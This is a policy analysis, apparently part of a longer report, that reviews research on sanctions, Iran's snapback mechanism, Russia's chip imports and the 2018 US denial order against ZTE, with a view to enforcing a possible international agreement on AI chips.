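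Andrew Coe argues in the roundtable that Miller neglects the Soviet Union. In his view, if the United States had let its friends have nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have let its own friends have them too, so the two colluded to stop everyone. American threats may therefore have worked partly because a country that defied them could not expect Soviet help in building a bomb. An AI agreement would lack this advantage if a violator could turn to a rival chip supplier.

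Miller has since argued, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), that a civil nuclear industry makes sanctions more damaging to a country, which gives it another reason not to seek weapons. But the threat has rarely been tested against friendly countries in recent years. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) notes that the United States has not had to sanction a partner government for seeking nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998. South Korea might become the next test, since its politicians and public now openly discuss acquiring a bomb. *Liberal Norms or Coercive Counterproliferation* (2025) finds it unclear how the United States would respond, given that it has accommodated Israel and India.

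### Snapback in the 2015 Iran agreement

A threat also needs a believable promise of relief, and Miller thinks the United States has made its promises much less believable. Iraq remained under sanctions after dismantling its programme. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO helped overthrow its leader. In 2018 President Trump left the Iran agreement and reimposed American sanctions, although the evidence showed that Iran was complying.

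That agreement, which Iran reached in 2015 with six powers and the European Union, limited Iran's enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The negotiators knew that once the UN Security Council had lifted its sanctions, Russia or China could veto any attempt to restore them. They therefore devised a procedure known as snapback, which the Council adopted in Resolution 2231:

1. A party that thinks another is breaking the agreement complains to a joint commission. The commission, the foreign ministers and an advisory board have about 35 days to settle the matter.
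2. If they fail, and the complaining party considers the breach significant, it can notify the Security Council.
3. The Council then has 30 days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
4. If it passes no such resolution, the old UN sanctions apply again.

Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back on its own by vetoing the resolution in the third step, so a violator could not count on an ally on the Council to protect it.

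States could still dispute who was entitled to use the procedure. The United States tried to use it in 2020, but most Council members held that it had lost the right by leaving the agreement. Britain, France and Germany invoked it by notifying the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the power was due to expire.

Iran kept to the main limits for about a year after the American withdrawal, then exceeded them in stages. The agreement capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent, but by 2021 Iran was enriching some uranium to 60 per cent. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor nuclear facilities. The three European governments offered to delay snapback if Iran readmitted the inspectors, accounted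 for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington.

On 9 September Iran agreed with the IAEA on a procedure for resuming inspections, but the Europeans thought the agreement was too little. Ten days later only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. Iran recalled its ambassadors from the three European capitals and later cancelled the inspection accord.

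The threat of snapback won a partial concession, which was lost when the threat was carried out. The threat had also failed to keep Iran within the limits after 2019. But by then American sanctions had taken away most of what Iran stood to lose, and its economy had begun to adjust to them, so restoring the UN measures added less harm than the negotiators had intended in 2015. The case is therefore a poor test of snapback in an agreement that is still providing its benefits. The bombing makes it even harder to tell which of Iran's decisions were responses to sanctions.

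A year later, governments still disagreed about whether the sanctions were in force. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, while the UN committee meant to oversee the sanctions was paralysed. On 17 September the United States asked the Council to extend the mandate of the independent experts who monitor the sanctions, and eleven members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the extension. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reported their argument that the nuclear deal had removed all UN measures against Iran. By 1 October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to do the monitoring, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral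 body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026). Snapback had stopped Russia and China from blocking the return of the sanctions, but it could not stop them from vetoing the monitoring or make them enforce sanctions they considered void.

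## How sanctions lose force as targets adapt

When the UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, the Iranian economy had already spent seven years adjusting to American ones. Most targets adapt in some way, so a sanction that doesn't work quickly may not work at all. This could explain why most studies link shorter sanctions with more success, but the same pattern could appear if no target adapted and the most stubborn ones held out longest. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need evidence on what happens to the target's trade and income, as well as on when targets give in.

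### How long episodes last

Morgan and colleagues report that 49.4 per cent of cases in the TIES dataset end within one year, 75 per cent within 2.7 years and 95 per cent within 8.9 years. Only 41 cases with a known end lasted longer. If those 41 are the remaining 5 per cent, the percentages cover about 820 of the 1,412 cases and leave out every dispute that was still running.

These figures imply that episodes end at a lower rate the longer they last. About 49 per cent end in the first year. After that, about 34 per cent of the remaining episodes end per year until 2.7 years have passed, and about 23 per cent per year from then on. Including the disputes that were still running would probably make the decline steeper.

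However, a case can end without the sanctions succeeding, and the figures include cases that never got past the threat stage. Some cases are recorded as ending at around one year only because of the rule for closing forgotten threats.

Episodes last an average of 2.4 years in TIES but 6.4 years in the Hufbauer collection. Morgan and colleagues attribute the difference to TIES's inclusion of threats, economic disputes and obscure cases. *From imposition to lifting* (Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues, 2026) gives an average of about 5.5 years for the Global Sanctions Database, a newer collection that covers only imposed sanctions.

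Sanctions also appear to be getting shorter, though much of the decline may come from counting only sanctions that have ended. In *Economic Sanctions*, Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) report that sanctions that began in the 1950s lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with 2.7 years for those that began in the 2010s. A sanction that began in 2015 and will last 20 years is not in the average yet.

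### When targets yield

Targets that change their policy under imposed sanctions do so within months. Morgan and Kobayashi take this finding from Krustev and Morgan's *Ending Economic Coercion* (2011), which used TIES to study why episodes end. Krustev and Morgan argue that bargaining between the two governments explains short episodes but not long ones. As a dispute drags on, bargaining matters less and changes in either country's ruling coalition matter more.

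McGillivray and Stam (2004) similarly found, in 47 sanctions cases, that a change of leader was strongly related to the end of sanctions, but only in non-democracies. A concession in the tenth year may therefore come from a new government that never strongly supported the disputed policy. The sanctions may or may not have helped bring that government to power.

By contrast, more than half of the successful sanctions in the older, 1990 Hufbauer collection took two years or more, according to van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk (1995), in *Why do sanctions need time to work?* They add that about one in three of the failures lasted a year or less, so senders often gave up early.

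The two findings are less contradictory than they seem. The Hufbauer collection is weighted towards prominent disputes, which tend to be long, while nearly half of TIES consists of trade disputes. The older data on duration are also imprecise. Van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk cite a check showing that rounding had overstated the length of nearly 10 per cent of the cases by a factor of four or more.

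Neither finding shows how likely a sanction is to work in a later year, because that depends on how many sanctions are still in force by then. Suppose that 10 of 100 sanctions succeed in the first year and the senders abandon 70 of the rest. If 5 of the remaining 20 succeed in the second year, most of the successes came in the first year, even though the success rate rose from 10 per cent to 25 per cent.

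### Learning against adjustment

Van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk built a model to explain why a target would hold out for years and then yield. In the model, the longer a sanction is in force, the more convinced the target becomes that the sender means to continue, which favours compliance. But the target's economy also adjusts over that time, which reduces the damage.

The model divides the damage into a temporary part, D, which shrinks as workers and capital move to other uses, and a permanent part, E, which no adjustment can remove. A share δ of the temporary damage survives each period. The target gains G from the disputed policy, and after t periods it believes with probability π that the sanction will continue. It yields when

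π(kδᵗD + E) ≥ G + (1 − π)kδᵗR.

The left side is the expected cost of defiance. On the right, R is what an economy that has not yet adjusted would gain from specialising for export if the sanction lapsed. The factor k gives less weight to effects that fade than to permanent ones.

In the paper's main example, D and E are both 1.5, G and R are both 1, and 80 per cent of the temporary damage carries over from each period to the next. The discount rate makes k about 0.36. The target initially puts the chance of the sanction at 50 per cent. It then updates as if it had seen sanctions follow in 7 of 14 earlier cases, adding one more case each period.

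| Periods under sanctions | Belief that they will continue | Temporary damage left | Expected cost of defiance | Expected gain from defiance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.50 | 1.02 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 56% | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 61% | 0.61 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 63% | 0.49 | 1.06 | 1.04 |

The target yields after five periods, even though two thirds of the temporary damage has gone by then. The cost of defiance has barely risen, and the target yields mainly because its economy has already adapted and would gain less if the sanction lapsed.

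The permanent damage, E, matters most. The target holds out for 16 periods if E is 1.3 instead of 1.5, and for 63 if E is 1.1. If E is 0.9, which is less than the target gains from its policy, it never yields. The target also learns less about the sender from the tenth period of sanctions than from the first. Van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk conclude that sanctions which have failed for a long time are probably a waste of money.

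In this model, advance warning hurts the sender, because a target that expects a sanction adjusts beforehand and has less to lose when it arrives. There is some evidence that this happens. Djankov and Su (2024), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions*, report a study by Sylvanus Afesorgbor which found that trade between sender and target rises after a threat, as firms stockpile. A standing threat can deter a target only if the target knows about it, but that knowledge also gives the target time to adjust.

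### Evidence that time works against the sender

Sajjad Dizaji and van Bergeijk estimated how the effect of sanctions on Iran would change over time. They used a vector autoregression, a statistical model in which each of several quantities depends on the past values of all of them, to trace the effects of a fall in oil and gas income caused by sanctions. According to van Bergeijk's *Can the Sanction Debate Be Resolved?* (2019), the fall in income pushed Iran's political system towards democracy, but the effect was statistically significant only in the first two years and turned negative after six or seven. He attributes the reversal to the economy's adjustment.

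The model covers only Iran, and its political outcome is the degree of democracy. The senders mainly wanted Iran to limit its nuclear programme, which a government can do without becoming more democratic, so the model does not show how pressure for a nuclear concession would have changed.

In most regressions that include duration as a possible explanation for success, longer sanctions succeed less often. But journals prefer striking results, so small studies may get published only when they happen to find large effects. A meta-analysis, which pools earlier results, can test for this publication bias by checking whether the least precise estimates are also the largest. Without the bias, those estimates should scatter evenly around the true value.

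Van Bergeijk and his colleagues have done this several times, with different results. In his 2019 article, based on 73 estimates, the effect of duration nearly disappears after correcting for bias. A working paper by Demena and others, *Does research on economic sanctions suffer from publication bias?* (2021), covered 36 studies and again found large bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (Demena and van Bergeijk, 2025) covered almost the same material, 37 studies of which 15 dealt with duration, but also recorded each study's dataset, method and other features. It still found modest to substantial bias, though shorter sanctions were now clearly more successful even after the correction.

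It is hard to put much weight on a result that depends so heavily on how one analyses the same studies. In the 2025 regression, the corrected effect strictly applies to a hypothetical study that has every recorded feature set to zero and so uses neither main dataset. The effect was smaller in studies that used those datasets. Versions of the Hufbauer collection supplied 84 per cent of the duration estimates, so the 15 studies are not independent tests.

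A more basic problem with using duration to explain success is that successful sanctions usually end soon after they work, while failed ones continue until the sender gives up. If senders are slow to give up, successes will be shorter than failures even when the chance of success is the same every year. A better method is to estimate the chance that a sanction still in force will end in the coming year, separating cases where the target complies from those where the sender gives up. Felbermayr and colleagues describe one such study, by José Caetano and others, which found that targets were less likely to comply with trade sanctions than with financial ones.

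### Stubborn targets

Even a yearly success rate can fall when nobody adapts. Suppose half of all targets are pliable, with a 60 per cent chance of yielding each year, and half are stubborn, with a 5 per cent chance. These chances never change. For an initial group of 1,000 targets, the average results are as follows.

| Year | Pliable targets left at the start | Stubborn targets left at the start | Targets that yield | Yearly rate |
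|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 325 | 32.5% |
| 2 | 200 | 475 | 144 | 21.3% |
| 3 | 80 | 451 | 71 | 13.3% |
| 4 | 32 | 429 | 41 | 8.8% |
| 5 | 13 | 407 | 28 | 6.7% |

The rate falls by four fifths in five years because the pliable targets give in early, so mostly stubborn ones remain under sanctions. The Morgan and Miers model is an extreme version of this selection effect, in which weak targets yield as soon as the sanction begins and tough ones never yield.

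Suppose instead that all targets are alike, and that each one's chance of yielding falls from 32.5 per cent to 21.3 and then 13.3 as it adapts. The record of who yielded when would be the same, but a sender should draw different lessons from it. If targets adapt, the sender should impose heavy sanctions at the start and spend money on closing off evasion. If targets differ but don't adapt, a pliable target that has held out for two years is as likely to yield in the third as it was in the first, and the sender loses only the cost of the sanction by waiting.

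Several kinds of data could separate the two explanations:

- Traits measured before the sanction, such as how much the government cares about the issue. If the rate falls just as fast among targets that look alike, adaptation becomes more plausible, though some differences will always go unmeasured.
- Repeated sanctions against the same government, which hold its stubbornness roughly constant.
- Yearly measures of the harm that remains. If adaptation is the cause, yielding should follow this harm and not the calendar. A target that cannot replace what it has lost should be as likely to yield in the fourth year as in the first.
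- Sudden changes in the pressure. If a third country closes a smuggling route in the fifth year and targets then begin to yield, they had been holding out because they had adapted. If nothing happens, they were probably stubborn all along.

The TIES dataset gives each sanction a single rating for its cost to the target, rather than one for each year, so it can't show whether that cost fell over time.

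### Harm to the economy over time

The best-known direct estimate of the harm from sanctions is by Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier, who in 2015 compared growth in 160 countries between 1976 and 2012, 67 of which had been under sanctions. Djankov and Su report that the study found multilateral sanctions cut annual growth in income per head by more than 2 percentage points. The effect lasted ten years and added up to a loss of 25.5 per cent.

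American sanctions did less harm, reducing growth by 0.75 to 1 percentage point a year for seven years. Djankov and Su put the total reduction at 13.4 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Seven years at 1 point a year comes to only about 7 per cent, so the two figures presumably come from different regressions.

Later estimates are far smaller. Djankov and Su report that a 2022 study of more than a thousand sanctions, by Kwon and others, found that sanctions lower income per head by 0.39 per cent at the time but have no long-run effect. They also report that Jerg Gutmann and others found no long-run harm to growth. However, Felbermayr and colleagues cite what appears to be the same 2022 study as evidence that the harm often outlasts the sanctions.

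Part of the gap probably comes from differences in the comparisons the researchers made. Countries under UN sanctions are often at war or in political crisis and would have grown slowly even without sanctions. Neuenkirch and Neumeier addressed this by using a narrower comparison group. Kwon and others used differences in how readily senders impose sanctions in general, which should depend little on conditions in any one target. Their later study also covers many more sanctions, and most sanctions are mild.

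Rogov, a political analyst, cites estimates that broad international sanctions cost 2.3 to 3.5 per cent of GDP at first, with the effect declining over about a decade. If this is an effect on growth, the country stops falling further behind once the effect fades, but it remains much poorer than it would have been unless it then grows faster than usual for a while. The estimates therefore do not show that sanctions stop doing harm after ten years.

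A target deciding whether to comply should care only about the harm that compliance would end. Sanctions could already have made a country 25 per cent poorer, and it might still gain nothing if they were lifted.

### Firms that pay once

Morgan and Kobayashi think this is usual, because firms pay most of the cost of a sanction once, at the start. Firms do most of the trading between countries, and governments impose sanctions by passing laws that bar them from it. The firms respond as they would to a new tax or a natural disaster that cut off a supplier. If a sanction stops trade worth $3 million a year, the target loses what its firms spend on adjusting, not $3 million every year until the sanction ends.

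Suppose, for example, that meeting the sender's demand would cost the target 6 units. A cutoff would cost its firms 8 units in the first few months and then 0.5 a year for ten years, or 13 in all. Before the cutoff, the target should yield. After the first few months, the 8 units are already lost and complying would save only the remaining 5, so the target should refuse.

This would explain why targets that yield to imposed sanctions do so within months. They wait to see how strictly the sender enforces the law. If enforcement is strict, they yield before their firms have paid most of the cost. Otherwise, they do not yield. Morgan and Kobayashi have not tested this explanation directly.

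Kwon and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check by studying trade during and after complete trade sanctions between 1950 and 2019 that senders later lifted. While in force, these sanctions cut trade between the sender and the target by about 58 per cent on average, with a plausible range of 19 to 78 per cent. Trade rebounded to above its pre-sanction level after sanctions that had lasted six years or less, but there was little sign that it returned even to that level after longer ones.

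The rebound counts against the strongest form of the adjustment-cost account, in which firms that have left do not find it worthwhile to come back. After a few years of sanctions, they often seem to return, or other firms take their place. The result for long sanctions fits the account better, but the evidence for it is narrow. About four fifths of the observations for sanctions of more than six years come from just two groups of country pairs, which the researchers grouped by the years their sanctions began and ended. Each group may be largely a single international campaign.

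The adjustment-cost account and van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk's model differ mainly over the size of the loss that remains after the target has adjusted and that would end if it complied. Morgan and Kobayashi think this loss is usually close to zero. For AI chips it might well be larger, and might even grow, because a country that replaces imported chips with worse ones of its own falls further behind each year if imported chips improve faster.

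### Trade through third countries

Targets often do much of their adapting by trading more with other countries. Djankov and Su describe Jamal Haidar's study of Iranian firms that exported goods other than oil. After the sanctions of 2008, two thirds of these exports went to countries that had not joined the sanctions, and total exports rose. Russia lost about $53 billion in exports between 2014 and the end of 2015, or 7.4 per cent of the exports economists would have expected, but its sales to Asia then grew strongly.

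The same thing happened on a larger scale after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. China and India bought 26 per cent of Russia's crude oil exports in 2021 and close to 75 per cent in the first quarter of 2023, according to figures cited by Felbermayr and colleagues. They also report estimates that the cost of trading with China, India and Turkey fell so far that Russia may have gained overall.

Researchers call a state that comes to the target's aid a black knight. Felbermayr and colleagues list such help among the factors that influence whether sanctions succeed. A sender can respond by penalising third parties that trade with the target. In 2014, for example, the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay the United States $8.9 billion for handling payments for sanctioned countries. The political scientist Bryan Early, who has studied how black knights affect the outcome of sanctions, regards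 such penalties as one of the main determinants of success. Felbermayr and colleagues cite an estimate that Cuba has lost more from the penalties' effect on its trade with other countries than from the loss of American trade.

Most of this evidence is about sanctions on the target's exports. A country that sells oil can look for buyers almost anywhere, but a country that needs advanced chips can buy them from only a few makers. If all of those makers are in the sanctioning coalition, third countries can only resell chips they bought from it. The sender then has to watch its own customers, which is easier than persuading a rival producer to stop selling, but still difficult because chips are small and valuable.

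### Russia's access to chips since 2022

Russia is the largest recent test of whether a coalition of suppliers can keep chips from a country determined to get them. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and its allies restricted exports of militarily useful technology, including chips. By May 2022, the White House was claiming that the controls had "strangled" Russia's access to critical technology.

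*Winning the Race of the Red Queen* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tougher sanctions, gives a less favourable account. Russia had expected the sanctions and prepared for them. It set up other ways to make payments and developed substitutes for Western goods, and its arms industry kept working under the new constraints. FDD wants allied governments to coordinate better on enforcing export controls and to penalise the banks and middlemen in China, Turkey and Central Asia that help Russia evade them, which suggests that the controls have not cut Russia off.

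FDD also argues that the purpose of the sanctions changed during 2022 from punishment to denial. If so, Russia's continued weapons production does not prove that the sanctions failed, because Russia might have made more or better weapons with free access to chips.

Customs records can help detect rerouted chips. If chip exports to a small neighbour of Russia jump, and that neighbour's exports to Russia then jump by a similar amount, someone is probably rerouting chips. But the value of the trade can mislead. Middlemen charge more for forbidden goods, so Russia might spend as much as before and receive fewer chips. Customs categories also group cheap controllers with advanced processors, and smugglers have an incentive to mislabel what they ship.

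Russia's experience does not carry over directly to AI. A missile needs a modest number of chips, many of them ordinary types that distributors worldwide keep in stock, while a large AI data centre needs tens of thousands of the most advanced processors. A small supply of chips that keeps a missile factory running could leave an AI developer far short of what it needs to train a leading model. But one advanced AI processor sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so a smuggler can make good money from a single suitcase of them.

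## The 2018 US ban on supplying ZTE and its reversal

ZTE, one of China's largest makers of telecoms equipment, halted its main operations in 2018, less than four weeks after the US government barred American suppliers from dealing with it. Russia's arms industry, by contrast, kept going after the United States and its allies restricted its supply of chips in 2022. The ban on ZTE was the penalty for breaking an earlier settlement, which makes the case unusually relevant to an AI agreement backed by a threat to withhold chips. But the government lifted the ban after 89 days, while President Trump was negotiating with China over trade, and the case can support two quite different conclusions.

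### Illegal sales and the first settlement

ZTE won contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars to build and run telecoms networks in Iran, using American equipment that US law barred it from supplying there. It also illegally shipped equipment to North Korea. In 2011 ZTE's legal department wrote a memorandum on how to evade the American rules, and the chief executive approved it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, later set out this history in its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*.

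Between 2014 and January 2016, ZTE falsely told investigators that it had stopped shipping to Iran in March 2012. Its outside lawyers did not know the claim was false. In early 2016 a team of employees destroyed or altered records of its business with Iran after that date. Each had to sign a secrecy agreement with a penalty of 1 million yuan (about $150,000) for breaking it.

In March 2016 the Commerce Department put ZTE on its Entity List, as Fortune (2017) reported. The department soon issued temporary licences that let most of the trade continue. Even so, ZTE began correcting its false statements on 6 April.

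In the March 2017 settlement, ZTE admitted 380 violations, 96 of them for obstructing the investigation. The penalties totaled $1.19 billion, of which ZTE paid $892 million. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2017), about $430 million of that payment was for the criminal case and $101 million went to the Treasury. The remaining $361 million went to the Commerce Department, which suspended another $300 million for seven years.

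The department also suspended a seven-year denial order. Both suspended penalties could take effect if ZTE broke the rules again or lied to the bureau. This was a standing threat against a single company, with a clear demand.

### The 39 employees

ZTE told the US government in a November 2016 letter that it was disciplining the people responsible, and confirmed in a July 2017 letter that it had done so. The letters covered 39 employees and officials. Some were to receive reprimands, and some were to lose 30 to 50 per cent of their 2016 bonuses.

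On 2 February 2018 the bureau asked for details, including pay records. ZTE admitted by telephone on 6 March that the letters were untrue. It had not sent the reprimands, and all but one of the employees concerned had received their bonuses. ZTE sent the reprimands that month and promised to deduct the money from later bonuses as far as Chinese law allowed.

ZTE asked for time to investigate itself. Its lawyers argued that it had no reason to risk a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid sending letters and cutting bonuses. The bureau replied that ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the investigation, and that if paying $892 million had not made the company honest, paying another $300 million probably would not either. On 15 April it activated the denial order in full.

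If the promised cuts averaged $50,000 for each of the 39 employees, lying would have saved ZTE about $2 million. ZTE later paid $1 billion to end the ban. Even ignoring lost sales, lying made financial sense only if the company thought the chance of being caught and punished was below about one in 500.

Perhaps ZTE did think the chance was that small. The Commerce Department had softened its restriction in 2016 and suspended its harshest penalties in 2017, and it discovered the lie only when it asked for the paperwork. But perhaps nobody at ZTE made the calculation for the company as a whole. Bargaining models treat the target as a single actor, but at ZTE people had to discipline their own colleagues and subordinates, while a ban would mostly hurt shareholders and other staff. In that case, threatening a bigger penalty would have done little to make ZTE comply, though checking the payroll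 earlier might have helped a lot.

In its public reply, carried by TelecomTV, ZTE stressed that it had spent over $50 million on export compliance in 2017 and given its American-supervised monitor more than 132,000 pages of documents. These measures had not prevented the false letter of July 2017.

### Why ZTE stopped within weeks

A senior ZTE official said in May 2018 that the company had paid 211 American exporters more than $2.3 billion in 2017. That was only about a seventh of its revenue, but ZTE could not sell a phone or base station that lacked even one essential chip. Reuters reported that the ban cut off chips, software and components. Replacing a processor usually means redesigning the circuit board, rewriting some of the software and testing the product again, which takes much longer than a few weeks.

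ZTE announced on 9 May, 24 days after the order, that its major operating activities had ceased. The order's wording suggests that ZTE stopped because of legal limits on using its parts, rather than because it had run out of them. According to ZTE's *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026), the ban covered any transaction involving controlled items "exported or to be exported from the United States". It therefore applied to parts already in ZTE's warehouses as well as to future deliveries. A stockpile would have been of little legal use, and a company that hoped to get the order lifted could hardly ignore its terms.

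The ban also covered servicing. The law firm Steptoe noted that nobody could use an American item to install, maintain or repair equipment in ZTE's possession, even if that equipment was not subject to US rules. Within days of the order, Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018) reported a broad impact on ZTE's customers and suppliers.

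ZTE had more than two years' warning, counting from its 2016 listing. In van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk's model, a target uses such a warning to adjust, which weakens the sanction when it comes. But ZTE had not adjusted enough. A state that lost access to new AI chips would probably have more time to adjust than ZTE did, because it could keep using the chips it already had.

### Trump's intervention and the June settlement

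On 13 May, four days after ZTE announced the halt, Trump wrote on Twitter that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get the company back into business quickly, and that too many jobs in China had been lost. The next day he wrote that the case also reflected the larger trade deal he was negotiating with China and his personal relationship with Xi.

A new settlement took effect on 8 June. It kept the structure of the old one but made nearly every part harsher.

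| | March 2017 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $892 million to three departments | A further $1 billion to the Commerce Department |
| Suspended fine | $300 million | $400 million, held in escrow at a US bank |
| Suspended denial order | Seven years | Ten years |
| Supervision | A monitor and six audit reports | Compliance coordinators whom the department chose and who answer to it, for ten years |
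| Leadership | Four officials dismissed | Entire board and senior leadership replaced |

The escrow account improves the design because the department no longer has to collect the suspended fine from a company that may resist or be short of cash. The coordinators monitor compliance as it happens, which addresses the weakness that let the false letters go undetected for so long. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* emphasises that this monitoring lets the department detect violations much faster.

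ZTE paid the $1 billion and deposited the $400 million. On 13 July the bureau ended the ban with its *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018).

Members of Congress from both parties had tried to prevent this. On 18 June the Senate passed its version of the annual defence bill by 85 votes to 10, with a provision that would have restored the ban. Negotiators from the two chambers later removed that provision. The final law stopped federal agencies from buying equipment from ZTE and its larger rival Huawei, but let ZTE keep buying American parts.

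If the Senate's provision had become law, ZTE would have lost its suppliers again after accepting the government's terms and paying. That might have made the penalty for the original lie more impressive. It would also have shown the next target that settling with the administration could not guarantee relief, the problem that Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro think researchers neglect.

### Did the ban succeed where the threat had failed?

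Judging only by the dates, imposing the ban appears to have worked after the threat of it had failed. ZTE left false statements uncorrected for nearly a year under a suspended denial order, then accepted much harsher terms 54 days after the order took effect. This fits Hovi and colleagues' theory that a target yields late when it discovers it has misjudged the sender.

But the threat did not fail completely. In the 2018 order, the bureau accused ZTE of lying about disciplining employees, but did not allege any new sales to Iran or North Korea. The suspended penalties may have deterred such sales, which mattered most to the United States. They may also have led ZTE to confess once the bureau asked for records, although the bureau believed ZTE only ever admitted what it had to.

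The ban's success is also less straightforward than it looks. By the time it took effect, ZTE had already sent the reprimands and promised to recover the bonuses. The order was to last until March 2025 and listed nothing ZTE could do to end it sooner, so it was closer to punishment than to coercion until the administration offered terms. ZTE would probably have accepted similar terms in April, so the 54 days reflect how long Washington took to make an offer more than how long ZTE could resist.

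The ban did make ZTE willing to accept almost any terms in exchange for relief. Morgan and Kobayashi think sanctions often lose this power as soon as they are imposed, because firms take most of their losses at the start and cannot recover them. ZTE, by contrast, could not adjust in time, stood to lose its whole business if the ban continued, and could resume buying as soon as the ban ended. Whether a state that lost its chip supply would be in the same position depends on how much of the damage renewed supply would repair.

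### Was the penalty bargained away?

A more critical reading is that the United States penalized ZTE for breaking an agreement, then gave up the penalty for the sake of wider talks with China. Trump's statements leave little doubt that the talks influenced his decision. It is less clear what the United States got in return. Its first large round of tariffs on Chinese goods took effect on 6 July, a week before the ban ended, and the two governments did not sign a trade deal until January 2020.

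ZTE bargained the ban down to 89 days, about 3.5 per cent of the almost seven years it had left to run. But it also paid more than three times the fine that the department had suspended in 2017, lost its leadership and accepted ten years of supervision. Another company considering a similar violation would expect the result to be very expensive, but would not necessarily expect to be destroyed, which is what the original threat had amounted to.

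Critics worry about what other potential targets learned from the reversal. Peterson found that targets resist more when the United States has recently backed down, which gives some support to this worry, though the United States did carry out its threat against ZTE before relenting. A later target might also conclude that the reversal depended on a president who wanted a trade deal and a home government with something to offer. A small company, or one from a less important country, could not count on either.

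People in China publicly discussed a different lesson. They worried that the United States could close a major Chinese company within weeks. Within days of the ban, *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper under the science ministry, began a series of 35 articles on technologies for which China depended on foreign suppliers. A company that privately expected to bargain its way out of a penalty would have no reason to announce it, so the lack of such statements is weak evidence that nobody drew that conclusion.

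Either lesson would weaken a later threat. Targets that expect a rescue will find the threat less believable, and targets that fear another ban will try to become less dependent. Leaving the ban in place could have avoided the first effect but not the second, which a longer ban might well have strengthened.

The two readings are compatible because they concern different decisions. Washington had leverage because it controlled parts that ZTE could not replace, and Trump's interest in the trade talks influenced when and for what purpose Washington used it. The case is good evidence that a cutoff can exert strong pressure, but poor evidence that a government will keep the penalty separate from its other dealings with the target's country.

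### A company as the target

TIES would not count this episode, because the dataset covers attempts to change a state's policy. ZTE could replace its entire board within weeks, but no government would agree to replace itself as part of a settlement. Few governments would let a foreign department choose officials to supervise them from inside, although they do sometimes admit international inspectors.

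The demand was also unusually easy to meet, because disciplining some employees and obeying export rules was a small burden for ZTE compared with losing its American suppliers. A state that broke an AI agreement might believe that complying would leave it weaker than a rival, and it could survive without new chips far longer than ZTE could without parts.

China's government took part in the bargaining and got a concession from Washington, even though the target was ZTE. If the target of a chip cutoff were a major power, it would negotiate on its own behalf and could use trade, minerals and military cooperation as leverage. The ZTE case therefore probably overstates how much a state would concede, and may understate the pressure on the sender to settle.

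### ZTE under the ten-year order

ZTE says the 2018 settlement has changed how it operates. It lists a board committee for export compliance, software that screens transactions automatically, and audits with the coordinator whom the Commerce Department chose. It now sells its compliance software to other Chinese firms. In a letter to business partners at the end of 2025, *首席出口管制合规官致业务合作伙伴的季度通讯稿*, its head of export compliance said the focus for 2026 would include compliance with China's own export controls. ZTE has an interest in presenting itself well, but as of August 2026, the Commerce Department had not activated the suspended order in more than eight years.

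A federal court in Texas had separately put ZTE on probation as part of the 2017 plea. The judge extended the probation by two years after the false letters came to light, and it ended in March 2022.

ZTE has remained dependent on American suppliers. The share of its revenue from the United States, Europe and Oceania fell from 25 per cent in 2017 to 13 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to FT中文网's *Still in U.S. doghouse, ZTE faces pressure from fresh allegations*. But a denial order restricts what a company can buy, and ZTE still bought chips from Qualcomm, Intel and AMD. Because it had kept its access to American chips, it had less reason than a banned company to pay for replacements.

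That dependence matters because the suspended ban could return. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was investigating whether ZTE had bribed foreign officials to win contracts in South America and elsewhere. A settlement could cost the company more than $1 billion, compared with its 2024 profit of $1.16 billion. One source said that the Commerce Department was reviewing whether the same conduct broke the 2018 agreement, which could lead it to reimpose the ban. ZTE's shares fell 13 per cent in Hong Kong after the report. The sources also said that any settlement would need the Chinese government's approval, so this dispute too could become part of wider bargaining between the two countries.

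In August 2026 ZTE reported no material progress in its communication with the Justice Department. That month the FCC, the American telecoms regulator, proposed a much smaller penalty of $188,491 against ZTE and another Chinese manufacturer, Hytera, in its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture and Order* (2026). The suspended denial order runs until June 2028. If ZTE complies until then, the government will waive both the order and the $400 million fine.

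## What withholding AI chips costs the countries that supply them

The ban on ZTE also hurt the American firms that supplied it. Threats should be less likely to work when carrying them out would cost the sender more, but few recorded threats would have cost the sender enough to test this. For AI chips, companies' accounts provide more direct evidence of the cost. Chip designers would lose less revenue than one might expect, but retaliation by the target can be very costly.

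### Enforcing a sanction against one's own firms

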